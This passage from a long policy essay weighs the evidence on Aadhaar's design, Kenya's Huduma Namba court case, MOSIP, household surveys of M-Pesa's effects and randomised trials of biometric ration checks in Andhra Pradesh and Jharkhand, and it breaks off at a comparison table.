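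Other defaults encoded a rather good value by favouring people whom paperwork usually shuts out. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014) describes them. A committee under the retired official N. Vittal limited the compulsory personal details to name, gender, address and date of birth, and let people give an age if they did not know the date. It left out caste, religion and place of birth, partly because people who could not supply such details might be turned away. It used a single box for the name because many Indians have only one. Someone with no documents could enrol through an "introducer", someone UIDAI had approved to vouch for others.

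The designers needed a central database for deduplication, but they tried to limit what it would reveal. A bank or a ration office could store a person's Aadhaar number, but the central database would hold no passport number, tax number or record of how the person had used the identity. UIDAI argued that this made it hard to assemble a profile of anyone. Yet the same document lists a "state view of residents across schemes" among the uses of the number, and a number shared by every department makes such a view much easier to build. In the foreword, Nilekani wrote that the authority had taken privacy standards upon itself because India had no digital privacy law, which left residents relying on UIDAI to restrain itself.

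### Two percent

According to another of Zelazny's footnotes, a fingerprint reader for everyday checks could be certified only if it rejected no more than 2% of genuine users and accepted no more than 0.01% of impostors in a test on 1,500 residents. Zelazny explains that the designers thought it more important to prevent impersonation than to spare someone a second try.

This ranking is sensible if a second try works. But as in the ration shop example, an average of 2% does not show whether the same people, those with worn fingerprints, fail every time.

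The designers knew that manual work can wear down fingerprints. Their biometrics committee had reported that ten fingerprints and a photograph could identify duplicates with more than 95% accuracy, that iris scans had reached 99% on Western data, and that it had no Indian data to predict the gain. UIDAI added iris scans anyway, partly because large numbers of manual workers would otherwise have failed to enrol. But when Zelazny was writing, the government certified only fingerprint readers for authentication, so a bricklayer with worn fingerprints could enrol using his irises and still need his fingerprints to use his number. Zelazny wondered whether iris scans would eventually replace fingerprints. Cost may explain why the government certified only fingerprint readers, since they are simple devices, but Zelazny gives no reason.

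UIDAI limited its role to issuing numbers and confirming identities, so the department that ran the ration shops was responsible for any fallback when authentication failed. Zelazny also described a plan to base each shop's future supplies on the number of customers it had authenticated. This would discourage shopkeepers from inventing customers, but it would also penalise those who gave rations to people whose fingerprints could not be matched.

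The lenient exception for people with disabilities let those without readable hands or eyes enrol, but it was also the easiest way to enrol someone who did not exist. In 2012 Indian newspapers reported that operators at 20 enrolment centres had used one man's login to enrol about 30,000 people in six months, some 870 of them under this exception. Zelazny could not establish how many of these records became valid.

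Officials responsible for India's population register, who were supposed to issue identity cards to citizens, objected that the rival Aadhaar database was enrolling people without checking their nationality. Some of these people had been vouched for by introducers who might have taken bribes. In 2012 the cabinet divided the country between the two programmes, and the authority running Aadhaar agreed to review its introducer rules. The separation of identity from citizenship was therefore a domestic political compromise as well as an engineering decision, and a country importing the design would not have made that compromise.

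### Legal identity and economic identity

United Nations members promised in 2015 to provide "legal identity for all, including birth registration" by 2030. The World Bank's *Inclusive and Trusted Digital ID Can Unlock Opportunities* (2019) ties digital identification to that goal. Much of the argument about Aadhaar's spread is about what the UN's phrase means.

For many lawyers, a person has a legal identity when the state records her birth and recognises her nationality, because other rights follow from those. The World Bank and the Center for Global Development used a looser definition in their 2017 principles on identification, under which a system provides legal identity if it gives people a credential that the government recognises as proof of who they are. USAID's *Identity in a Digital Age* adopted this definition but preferred the term "official identity", because the credential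 does not establish citizenship. Critics call the result an "economic" or "transactional" identity. A person can use it to collect grain and open a bank account, but it will not help her get a passport or answer an official who says she is a foreigner.

*Paving a Digital Road to Hell?* (2022), from New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, makes the fullest case against the World Bank. It argues that the Bank and its Identification for Development programme spread a model, drawn heavily from Aadhaar, that gives people a means of making transactions but avoids questions of status and rights. It accepts that the promoters mean well, but finds the promised benefits unproven and the harms, including exclusion and surveillance, increasingly well documented. Campaigners complained in Privacy International's *Letter from global CSOs to the World Bank* that new systems were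 "arbitrarily de-linked from legal status".

The Indian designers gave reasons for their defaults, so it is unfair to call those defaults arbitrary. In an essay for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, an identity consultant who has advised the Bank doubts that the reasons hold elsewhere. Enrollers in India could accept any of 106 kinds of document, and by 2016 fewer than 3 in 10,000 people had enrolled without valid papers. Countries with poor paper records cannot count on so few people lacking documents. The consultant also found that identity systems in many African countries cost five to ten times as much per person as India's, and recommends starting with the registration of births and deaths.

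In a survey that Zelazny quotes, Arun Sundararajan and Ravi Bapna found that fewer than 30% of Indian households had even one member with identification that was valid outside their home area. Most of the rest relied on documents such as ration cards. This finding supports the case for Aadhaar, while the figure of 3 in 10,000 seems to undermine it. Both can be true because nearly everyone had a document that would get them enrolled, but many had none that a bank in another state would accept. Aadhaar solved the problem of moving around with weak documents, which is smaller than the problem of having none but important for migrant workers.

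Aadhaar's designers kept it neutral on citizenship, but it did not stay neutral everywhere in India. In Assam, the consultant writes, officials linked issuing Aadhaar numbers to decisions about who was a citizen. The software did not require this, but officials found the number useful in the state's dispute over migration.

The Bank promoted a model by lending money, publishing principles and giving Nilekani a seat on an advisory council. These facts do not establish that a particular government would have built something different without the Bank, and Kenya's planning began years before the Bank's programme.

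### Was Huduma Namba a copy?

The claim that Kenya copied Aadhaar comes largely from one witness, the Indian computer security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long had trouble getting identity cards, called him in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others*, which the High Court of Kenya decided in 2020. He testified that the Kenyan system was "functionally and architecturally similar" to Aadhaar and would bring the same risks. His grounds were that both used biometrics to weed out duplicates, gave each person a unique number and kept a central database.

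Under cross-examination, the witness conceded that he had not read any technical documents on the Kenyan system. He had assumed that it used matching software from OT-Morpho, a French company now called IDEMIA, because identity programmes usually did. He had worked from the data form and the government's court papers because the government had not published the design.

The state's expert, software engineer Brian Omwenga, rejected the comparison with Aadhaar on the ground that Aadhaar relied only on fingerprints. Aadhaar also takes two iris scans and a photograph, while the Kenyan registration took only fingerprints and a photograph. Omwenga had not worked on the technical side of the Kenyan system and admitted that he could not confidently explain what it was.

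Kenyan officials traced Huduma Namba to a concept paper written in the president's office in 2000 and to a task force that in 2006, three years before UIDAI existed, recommended a central population register and a number for every resident from birth. In 2017, a study by the information ministry and UNICEF called for a "single source of truth" on citizens. Jerome Ochieng, a senior official at the ministry, said that delegations had visited the Netherlands, Estonia, Malaysia and the Philippines, and that the government had learned from the mistakes of India and Ghana. He and other officials said that Kenyans had written the software and that OT-Morpho had supplied only the registration kits, about 31,000 of them.

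Another expert for the state, Muchemi Wambugu, named Estonia as the model because it also linked a central register to separate databases. But Estonians prove their identity with a card and a PIN, and a witness for the other side described the Estonian system as the opposite of Kenya's integrated one. Huduma Namba seems to resemble Aadhaar at least as closely, though the resemblance is weakest in the defaults that matter most to someone without papers.

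| | Aadhaar, as UIDAI described it in 2014 | Huduma Namba, as officials described it in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no documents | An approved introducer can vouch for her | She must first obtain an identity card, birth certificate or similar document |
| Personal details | Four, plus optional phone and email | Many more, including employment and farming |
| Biometrics | Ten fingerprints, two irises, photograph | Fingerprints and photograph |
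| Links to other databases | Others store the number; the centre stores none of theirs | A master register gathers and checks data from other agencies |
| Citizenship | Not recorded | Covers citizens and registered foreigners, and supports their identity documents |

The employment and farming questions were there because other ministries had asked for them, according to Karanja Kibicho, the top civil servant at the interior ministry. Indian states had wanted extra details too, but Sharma recalled that enrolment staff seldom bothered to collect them. The demand for existing papers also came from Kenya. It brought into the new system the vetting committees that already made some Nubians and members of border communities prove that they were Kenyan. A faithful copy of Aadhaar, with introducers to vouch for people without papers, would have been easier on them at enrolment, so domestic politics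 explains this burden better than a foreign design does.

In the case, critics of the government cited the World Bank's principles on identification as a standard that Kenya had failed to meet. Kibicho replied that the system complied with them and that they did not bind Kenya anyway. The Bank's documents could thus restrain a government as well as encourage one, if the government chose to follow them.

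Some motives remain unknown. The 2018 law allowed the state to record DNA, and Kibicho said the drafters had wanted the law to include as many unique identifiers as possible but did not intend to collect DNA. He said this after the lawsuit began, when it was a convenient explanation, so minutes from the drafting would be better evidence. Ochieng confirmed that the government had carried out but not published an impact assessment, the study of privacy risks that Kenyan law now requires for high-risk systems.

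### MOSIP and the case for open code

Omwenga had told the court that the sensitive parts of an identity system should run on closed software, because open code attracts attackers. The programmers behind the Modular Open-Source Identity Platform (MOSIP) chose open code instead. They work at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore, which says it started the project in 2018 with money from the Gates Foundation, the Norwegian aid agency and two Indian trusts. The Gates Foundation says the aim is to bring the benefits of a system like Aadhaar to other countries, which could not simply copy India's.

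MOSIP's defenders argue that it separates the useful part of Aadhaar from Indian control. Any government can use the code for free, and the Inter-American Development Bank's *MOSIP* recommends it as a way to avoid dependence on one vendor. A ministry can run it on its own servers, decide which details to collect and write its own enrolment rules. This is a real transfer of power compared with M-Pesa in 2007, when its owner kept the main servers in Britain. If a country that uses MOSIP turns away people without birth certificates, its own officials bear most of the responsibility.

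Critics can accept all this and still object to building a biometric database before repairing the birth register, and configurable software makes that database cheaper to build. Permission to change the code is also of little use to a ministry without engineers, which must still buy scanners. Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026) includes a guide to the marketplace of vendors that has grown around the free platform.

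S. Rajagopalan, MOSIP's president, said the project would succeed when a country could say "I don't need IIIT-Bangalore", according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP prepares to launch Inji digital wallet for all, identity verification tool*. There has been some progress towards that. Biometric Update's *Co-creation gives MOSIP development a lift on path to sustainability* reported in July 2026 that Ethiopian and Cambodian teams had helped to write new tools.

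By February 2026, MOSIP had signed agreements with 29 countries, most of them in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP Connect 2026 targets sustainability, practical use cases for digital ID* (2026). By May, it counted 14 national rollouts and more than 185 million identities, Biometric Update reported. These figures don't show how many governments changed the default settings, or tried and failed, which would be the best test of the claim that governments set their own rules.

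## Household surveys: what M-Pesa changed in Kenya

The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack began surveying 3,000 households across most of inhabited Kenya in September 2008, a year and a half after M-Pesa's launch. Their interviewers kept going back until 2014, and development agencies have quoted the results ever since.

### After a bad month

Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, studied 2,282 households that they had interviewed in 2008 and again in 2009 or 2010. Between the two interviews, the share with at least one M-Pesa user rose from 43% to 70%. At each interview, at least half the households reported an unexpected setback in the previous six months, often an illness.

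Kenyans had long helped their relatives through such setbacks, but distance made it expensive. The average transfer in the survey came from about 200 kilometres away, a bus ride of about $5, which made it impractical to deliver small sums in person. People who couldn't travel gave the cash to a friend or a bus driver, and thieves took some of it. M-Pesa charged about 40 cents per transfer, plus 1–2% on withdrawal. Jack and Suri therefore expected users to receive more transfers after a setback, from more people, and to cut their spending less.

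They tested this by comparing households with themselves over time. In simplified form, they estimated:

log consumption per person = household's usual level + *γ* × setback + *μ* × user + *β* × (setback × user)

Here *γ* measures how much a setback cuts spending in a household without M-Pesa, and *β* measures how much smaller that cut is in a household with it. If *β* is zero, M-Pesa did not reduce the cut.

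After a setback, consumption fell by about 7% in households without M-Pesa and did not detectably fall in households with it. The 7% estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error just includes zero. The gap between users and non-users is more certain, and it was clearest outside the richest two-fifths of the sample. Users were also about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from others after a setback. When someone fell ill, both groups paid large medical bills, but households without M-Pesa cut back on food and other things to do so, while users paid with money from relatives.

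The users were also richer and better educated than the non-users, and more of them had bank accounts, any of which could help a family through a bad month. Jack and Suri controlled for the cushioning effect of each trait, and the gap remained. Because households choose whether to use M-Pesa, they then replaced use with the number and nearness of M-Pesa agents, which households mostly do not choose. Agents roughly quadrupled between the surveys, mostly near households that already had one nearby. The extra agents still mattered because 31% of agents ran out of electronic money at least once a fortnight, and their customers had to go elsewhere.

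This method fails if Safaricom put its agents in places that were already doing well. Jack and Suri argue that it could not have done so, because it had more applications than it could handle and its managers didn't know where their agents were. They make an exception for Nairobi, which they left out of most of the analysis. They also found, in rural surveys from before M-Pesa existed, that areas that later gained many agents had coped no better with poor rains than other areas.

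Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, a replication for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), rewrote the analysis from the published description and got the same main results. When Alinaghi matched users with non-users of similar background, the loss among non-users grew to about 15%. Jack and Suri had also used agents to predict which households would adopt M-Pesa, but these predictions became too poor to rely on once Alinaghi added more controls. Alinaghi also doubted that agents, who earn commission, would ignore how wealthy a place was, and could not obtain the pre-launch surveys needed to check this again. The simpler comparison between households with more and fewer agents nearby still matched the published result exactly. M-Pesa very probably protected families from setbacks, but the size of the protection is uncertain.

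### How 194,000 households left poverty

In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack (2016) examined whether mobile money helped households escape poverty, beyond getting them through a bad month. They counted the agents that had opened within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010, then looked at how the household was living in 2014. They compared households within the same small administrative area so that differences between rich and poor districts wouldn't skew the results. By 2014 they had dropped Nairobi and lost 35% of the original households elsewhere, which left about 1,600.

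Each additional M-Pesa agent was associated with about 1.2% more consumption per person, and about 3.1% more in households headed by women. Among female-headed households, those that had gained six agents consumed 18.5% more than those that had gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty (living on less than $1.25 a day) was 9 percentage points lower.

The overall effect vanished when measured by the change in consumption since 2008. Households headed by women gained a little, and those headed by men may have lost a little. Gubbins (2017), in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, suggests that M-Pesa may have helped move money from better-off families headed by men to families headed by women, most of whom are raising children alone. That would benefit the women, but it would not make Kenya as a whole richer.

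Suri and Jack based the well-known figure of 194,000 households lifted out of extreme poverty on the effect of new agents. Each new agent cut the chance of being extremely poor by 0.7 percentage points, and the average household in the sample gained 4.7 agents, for a total reduction of about 3.3 points. They applied this to the households in the 2009 census, leaving out Nairobi and the north and removing another 17% to allow for dropouts, which implies a base of about 5.9 million households. In the *Supplementary Materials for The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, they call this a "back of the envelope calculation" and say they chose low inputs to produce a lower bound.

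Suri and Jack's estimate that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty may not be an accurate national count. Statistical uncertainty in one input alone gives a range of roughly 90,000 to 300,000 households. Suri and Jack also deliberately sampled more heavily where there were more agents and, as Gubbins points out, left out places that had no agent in 2008. The average Kenyan household therefore probably gained fewer agents than the sample's average of 4.7.

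The other headline figure was that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail. Because Suri and Jack tested many outcomes, they corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck. After the correction, the P value for women's move into business was 0.15, well above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the P value for the move out of farming remained well below it. The two jobs can also be hard to tell apart. Suri told MIT News that a woman who used to grow vegetables might "now take your vegetables to the market and sell them", and she could describe herself as a farmer or a trader.

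Survey dropouts do not seriously undermine the finding that M-Pesa raised consumption. In communities where interviewers found most of the original households again, the effect was larger, at about 3% per agent. But in those communities, households headed by women did not clearly gain more than others, so the evidence that M-Pesa especially helped women is weaker than the evidence that it helped households overall.

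### The case against

Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, criticized the 2016 paper on six grounds. They saw a precedent in a 1998 study by two World Bank economists, which reported that small loans greatly helped poor women in Bangladesh. Lenders copied the approach around the world before other researchers found serious flaws in the study.

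Critics first complain that Suri and Jack ignored business failure. Almost 46% of small Kenyan firms close within a year, so many of the women who opened a kiosk must have lost it. This is true, but Suri and Jack measured household consumption in 2014, whether or not the kiosk had survived. Their average therefore already includes the effects of failed businesses, except where a failed trader moved away and the interviewers could not find her.

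Their point about displacement is harder to answer. Suppose a woman near six new agents opens a kiosk and takes customers from a rival two kilometres away, where no agents opened. The comparison counts both her gain and her rival's loss as part of the benefit, although the area as a whole is no richer. If she buys her stock from that neighbour, the comparison could instead understate the benefit, because the neighbour gains too. Suri and Jack did not measure either effect.

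Bateman and colleagues also say the study left out debt, which M-Pesa had made much easier to run up, sometimes to pay for gambling. Suri and Jack did look at borrowing, and found that households headed by women were slightly less likely to have taken a loan where the number of agents had grown. But their last interviews were in 2014, when phone lending was still new, so they could not have seen most of the problem.

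The fourth objection is about profit. Safaricom made a record profit of $620 million in 2019, and Bateman and colleagues describe its fees as "digital mining" of the poor for the benefit of foreign shareholders. At the time Vodafone held 40% of the company, mostly foreign investors held another 25%, and the Kenyan state held the remaining 35%. A good part of the dividends therefore stayed in Kenya, though less will if the disputed sale to Vodacom stands. The survey results are also net of fees, because they reflect what families could consume after paying them. Families can gain from a service even if its owners take more of the value than they should, and a household survey measures only the effect on families.

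Transfers help most if one has relatives with money to send, and Bateman and colleagues argue that M-Pesa therefore rewards people who already have well-off connections. There is some evidence against this. Jack and Suri found the strongest cushioning among poorer families, and *Transaction Networks*, by Jack, Ray and Suri, found that M-Pesa users had wider networks with more giving in both directions. But someone whose whole family is poor and lives in the same drought gets little from a faster way to move money. Phone money may also loosen family obligations. *Mobile Money*, a 2023 research review by Suri, Aker and colleagues, describes a trial in Mozambique in which farmers whose closest friends also received accounts lent less to people around them.

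The critics' last objection, that the study had no control group, is the weakest as stated. The households that gained few or no agents were the control group, and 55% of the sample gained none. The critics' better argument about the method is that agents may have opened where people were already wealthier. The supplementary tables show no link between a household's wealth in 2008 and the number of agents that later opened nearby. They do show that households with bank accounts gained about 0.4 more agents than others, which is small compared with the average gain of 4.7 but not negligible.

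Bateman and colleagues also suggest that the study may have served to produce the results its sponsors wanted, since the Gates Foundation and a Kenyan body that promotes financial services funded it. They offer no evidence that the funding changed the results. Alinaghi's replication, which the Gates Foundation also helped fund, checked only the 2014 paper, so it cannot settle an argument about the 2016 one. On the evidence so far, M-Pesa probably reduced poverty somewhat, but the national total is a rough guess that too many reports have presented as a count.

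### Loans and the credit score

When Jack and Suri first surveyed households, M-Pesa did not offer loans. Safaricom later partnered with the Commercial Bank of Africa, a Kenyan bank, to offer M-Shwari, a savings and loan account that customers open from a menu on an ordinary phone. More than 10 million Kenyans had an account by April 2015. According to Suri and Jack's supplement, the bank uses each customer's history of mobile money use and airtime purchases to decide who may borrow and how much.

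In *Fintech and household resilience to shocks*, Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021) used this score to compare customers just above the cut-off for a loan with those just below it. The two groups are nearly identical, so any later difference between them is probably due to the loan. About a third of those who qualified borrowed, and they did not simply replace loans from elsewhere. Access to the loans made households 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something because of a setback, a benefit that people just below the cut-off missed.

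The loans were expensive. M-Shwari charged a fee of 7.5% for 30 days, so someone who took a new 1,000-shilling loan every month for a year would pay about 900 shillings in fees. In a survey published in 2018 by CGAP, a financial inclusion group housed at the World Bank, 12% of Kenyans who had borrowed digitally said they had defaulted and nearly half had paid late. Graham Wright of the consultancy MicroSave reported in 2017 that credit bureaus had blacklisted about 2.7 million Kenyans, some 400,000 of them over debts of less than $2. These figures cover many lenders, some much harsher than M-Shwari, and the central bank only began to license digital lenders in 2022. They may seem to conflict with the 6.3 points, but both can be true. A loan can help one family through an illness even if another family's loan ruins its credit record, and a study of people near the cut-off is weak evidence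 about heavy borrowers who took loans from several apps.

To a large extent, automated scoring brought in a value that the transfer service lacked, that of judging customers by credit risk. M-Pesa charged everyone the same tariff and asked for little more than an identity document. It did not need to assess whether a customer was a good risk, because nobody can send money she has not deposited. A lender does need to, and M-Shwari's score ranks people by how they use their phones. A careful farmer who seldom buys airtime may look worse than a salaried clerk who buys it daily. Customers also created these phone records for another purpose, and most cannot see how much weight the bank gives them.

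The score encodes a value by the test used earlier, because other designs existed, such as a small first loan for everyone or the group lending that Faulu practised, and the people with thin phone records whom the formula disadvantages had no say in it. But a lender that wants its money back has to rank borrowers somehow, and Faulu's weekly groups judged their members too, perhaps more harshly. A Kenyan bank and a Kenyan phone company added the score years after the imported software arrived, under a Kenyan regulator that was slow to police the wider market, so the harm from small loans owes more to domestic decisions than to the British design.

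### South Africa and India

M-Pesa's design was probably not the main reason for its success in Kenya, since it failed in two other countries where Vodafone's companies launched it. Vodacom introduced it in South Africa in 2010, hoping for ten million users, but had only about 76,000 active users when it announced the closure in 2016. Vodafone's Indian business launched M-Pesa nationally in 2013 and closed it in 2019.

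Kenya's conditions were unusual. Suri, Aker and colleagues report that in 2007 almost a third of Kenyan households lived more than ten kilometres from a bank branch. Safaricom had 78% of the mobile market in 2010, so most people's relatives were already on its network, and its airtime dealers could become agents very quickly. The central bank remained permissive after the launch, rejecting Kenyan banks' lobbying to have M-Pesa regulated as a bank.

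South Africa had few of these advantages. Most adults already had a bank account, and regulations required Vodacom to work through a bank. India had several large phone companies, so no single network was likely to include most of a customer's family. Its government also backed a rival system, starting with a 2014 campaign that opened hundreds of millions of basic bank accounts, often using Aadhaar to check identity. From 2016, a public payment system let people send money between banks from their phones for free.

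M-Pesa fit poorly and failed where the gap it filled in Kenya was smaller or where somebody else filled it. Mobile money has still spread outside Kenya. Suri, Aker and colleagues report that 51% of people over 15 have an account in Uganda and 39% in Tanzania. Both countries have many times more agents than bank branches, while Nigeria, where adoption is only 9%, had fewer agents than branches. They warn that such comparisons cannot prove what caused success, because the countries differ in many other ways. Even so, an official who wants to import M-Pesa because it cut poverty in Kenya should first check how many bank branches their own country has and who sells airtime there.

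### One tariff for everyone

The household panel is good evidence on welfare because interviewers asked people what they had eaten, bought and received, and went back to ask again. But we can't use it to tell whose interests M-Pesa's design put first. Safaricom charged more for a withdrawal if the recipient had not registered with M-Pesa. The higher charge suited the company because it encouraged people to sign up, but it fell on the people least connected to the service. Families could be better off under this tariff than without M-Pesa, and still worse off than if Safaricom had charged less for these withdrawals.

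Suri and Jack could not test how much more a cheaper M-Pesa would have helped households. They compared households with many agents nearby to households with few, and all of them faced the same rules. The transfer fee stayed at 30 shillings throughout their first four surveys, so no family in the sample paid less.

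## Randomised trials: biometric checks in Indian welfare

Two Indian states drew lots to decide which areas would get biometric checks first, allowing the kind of comparison that the Kenyan surveys lacked. The same three economists studied both reforms. The first helped almost everyone it reached, while the second cut more than a million people off from subsidised food.

### Andhra Pradesh: an optional card

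Andhra Pradesh launched biometric Smartcards for welfare payments in 2006, before Aadhaar existed, and restarted the rollout in 2010 in eight districts where the banks had made little progress. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, used the restart to run a randomised trial. The districts had about 19 million rural residents. The team randomly chose which of 296 sub-districts would get the cards first (112), next (139) and last (45). Because the middle group came in between, the team had over two years to compare the first group with the last.

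The cards covered pensions and a scheme that guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Workers used to collect their wages at a post office, which was often far away. Many handed their passbooks to a local official who withdrew the cash for them. The official could report more work than people had done, or claim wages in the name of a real person who had neither worked nor been paid.

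Under the new system, a recipient put a card into a reader, which compared her fingerprint with the one stored on the card's chip. A woman from the village, hired by the bank's contractor, then gave her the cash. The reform changed who paid people and where, as well as how they proved their identity.

Only about half of payments used the new system after two years, but the gains were large. The time workers spent collecting each payment fell by 22 minutes from 112, and their wages arrived six to ten days sooner. Their weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending on it stayed the same. Leakage from the scheme fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, and pension leakage fell by 47%. The share of households that had worked on the scheme rose by 7 points from 42%, apparently because officials who could no longer report fake work had to provide real work, while pension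 enrolment did not change.

Muralidharan and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the village agents from that of the fingerprint check. Wages came faster for everyone in the converted villages, with or without a card, but only cardholders received more money. This suggests that the agents sped up payment and the fingerprint check reduced theft. Individuals did not receive cards at random, though, so the evidence for these separate effects is weaker than for the overall results.

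The team found no sign that poorer households lost out. Households in Smartcard areas did at least as well as those at the same rank in the comparison areas, from the worst-paid to the best-paid. Some families could still have lost out while others took their place in the ranking, but a large group losing its benefits would probably have shown up in this comparison.

The fallback was probably a large part of the reason. People without a card could collect cash from the same village agent, who recorded the payment on a paper roster. J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*, that the state nearly dropped the cards in 2013 after complaints from local officials, but kept them after seeing the results. India's finance ministry cited the trial in two of its annual economic surveys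 to argue for biometric checks in all anti-poverty schemes. Jharkhand later adopted the checks without anything like the paper roster.

### Jharkhand, phase one: a finger for every sale

Jharkhand, in eastern India, introduced Aadhaar checks in the public distribution system, which sells grain to poor households at 80–90% below the market price. Dealers can make a large profit by selling this grain on the open market instead. In August 2016 the state began giving dealers fingerprint readers, which in most shops checked customers' prints against the central Aadhaar database. Households first had to link at least one member's Aadhaar number to their ration card.

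In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) randomly chose 87 of 132 sub-districts where dealers would get biometric readers first. Dealers in the other 45 got them about nine months later. The team surveyed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries and compared what they received with the state's records of the grain it had sent.

In the areas still waiting for biometric readers, the state sent out goods worth 579 rupees per card per month and households received 463 rupees' worth, so leakage was 20%. Most of the loss came from the 15% of households that got nothing in a given month. At most 3% of cards belonged to "ghost" households that did not exist, and nearly all the rest belonged to real people who wanted their grain.

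*Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) distinguishes identity fraud, in which someone collects benefits under a false name, from quantity fraud, in which a dealer gives a real customer too little. A fingerprint reader can stop identity fraud but does not by itself stop quantity fraud.

Phase one did not reduce leakage, which rose by a statistically insignificant 14 rupees per card. The average household received as much as before, but the cost of collecting it, in time and money, rose 17%, from 41 to about 48 rupees a month. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month.

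The share of households that got nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, a result of borderline statistical significance. The effect was much clearer among the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card at the start, which became 10 percentage points more likely to get nothing and lost an average of 49 rupees' worth of goods a month. These households were also poorer and less educated than the others.

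These households could not use the official fallback, a one-time code that the system could send to the customer's phone after three failed scans. The dealer first had to pick the customer from a list of family members with linked numbers, which was empty for a household with no linked numbers. Even among people with linked numbers, few had a working phone that was correctly registered with Aadhaar. The team found no worse results where mobile coverage was weak, so a bad signal mattered less than critics had feared.

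### Jharkhand, phase two: smaller deliveries

Before the reform, the state sent each shop enough grain for all its registered customers every month, regardless of how much the dealer had handed out. In July 2017 it began what officials called reconciliation, subtracting the grain that each dealer should still have had according to the biometric readers' records.

Suppose a dealer needs 100 kg of grain a month to serve everyone but records sales of only 85 kg. After eight months, the records show 120 kg in his store, so the state sends him nothing for the next month. His customers may then go without if he has already sold that grain on the open market.

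The state counted each shop's undistributed grain from the day the shop got its reader. Shops in the first areas had eleven months of records and an average of 7,715 kg of undistributed grain, compared with 3,346 kg in the areas with two months of records.

| First month of reconciliation | Areas with eleven months of records | Areas with two months of records |
|---|---|---|
| Value of grain the state sent, per card | down 182 rupees (37%) | down 92 rupees (19%) |
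| Value that households received | down 62 rupees | down 20 rupees |
| Leakage | down 121 rupees | down 72 rupees |
| People who got nothing | up 13 points | up 4.3 points |

Leakage fell this time, but in the areas with longer records, a third of the state's savings came from cardholders receiving less. Many customers also gave fingerprints for sales larger than the amount they took home. The later surveys had fewer questions, so the estimate of time and money spent covers only phase one. Dealers and cardholders hated reconciliation, and the state suspended it after four months and brought it back in August 2018.

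### How many people lost their food

Muralidharan and colleagues scaled up results from a survey of thousands of households to estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people entitled to subsidised food lost access to it at some point. For phase one, they applied the 2.4-point increase to 12.3 million people in the first group of sub-districts and seven other districts, which gives about 300,000. For phase two, they applied the 13-point increase to the same people and the 4.3-point increase to another 2.8 million, which gives 1.7 million. The phase-two total would be 1.2 million if the seven other districts had instead got their readers late. Adding the two phases gives 1.5 to 2 million.

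The phase one estimate of 2.4 points is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from just below zero to about 5 points, so the true number of people could be anywhere from almost none to more than 600,000. The phase two estimate is larger and better supported. Both cover people who got nothing in a given month. Many of them probably got grain again later, but a month without rations is serious for a family that depends on them.

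Other households lost their ration cards. Between October 2016 and May 2018, the state deleted 144,161 cards in the ten study districts, about 6% of the total and three times the share it had removed in the previous two years. It deleted 36% of the cards without a linked Aadhaar number and 2% of those with one. Unlinked cards were more likely to be fake, but fakes were so rare that 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households, which suggests that about 127,000 real households lost their cards. This figure comes from a simple comparison outside the trial, and some of these households may not have been eligible, though most rural households in Jharkhand are.

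The state government had called these cards fake, and in September 2017 it listed their cancellation among its achievements. Six days later Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl whose family's card the state had cancelled, died after prolonged hunger.

### "Pain without gain"

In June 2017 the economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi, with a colleague, had surveyed 890 households in 32 villages about the same reform. They concluded that Aadhaar checks had brought "pain without gain". In September 2020 they argued on the website Ideas for India that the larger study supported their verdict and that Muralidharan and colleagues had oversold it.

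They first objected to how Muralidharan had described the evidence. He had told the public that leakage went down and called the evidence experimental, but the fall came in phase two, which the state had launched everywhere at once. In a reply, also on Ideas for India, Muralidharan and colleagues accepted that they should have made the difference clear. They stood by the result, pointing out that deliveries and leakage fell abruptly in the month when reconciliation began, and fell further where dealers had more grain on their books. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no similar drop.

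The critics' more important objection was that the fall did not last and was a one-time recovery of grain that dealers had stolen earlier. The study's own estimates support them. In the areas with longer records, leakage on the fitted trend was 121 rupees per card below normal in July and about 32 rupees above normal in October, when households were still getting about 23 rupees less than usual. Muralidharan and colleagues considered July a better guide to the long run, because the state was still applying its rules then and later granted many exemptions. That is a fair reason to discount October, but it leaves July as the only good month of evidence.

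They also estimated what would have happened if the state had forgiven dealers' past shortages and started counting from zero. Because the lottery had decided which dealers built up large balances, they could compare shops with more and less grain on the books and project the result back to a balance of zero. On this estimate, leakage would have fallen by 77% and households would have lost nothing. The critics called this very speculative. The projection doesn't go far beyond the data, since 15% of shops had balances of less than a tenth of a month's grain. But it assumes that eleven months with a reader affected a shop only through its balance, and dealers and customers may also have changed their habits in that time.

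A fresh start would also do little to help someone like Olasi, the critics' example of a widow with rough fingers, because a dealer who gives her rice without a fingerprint match now has to pay for it himself. Zelazny described a similar plan in 2012, so this risk was visible long before Jharkhand took it.

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) wrote in a closing comment in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the other side still had no clear solution to exclusion. They added that an adviser to the government might recommend more uses of Aadhaar, while an adviser to cardholders might warn them against it.

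### Why the two states got different results

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised grain |
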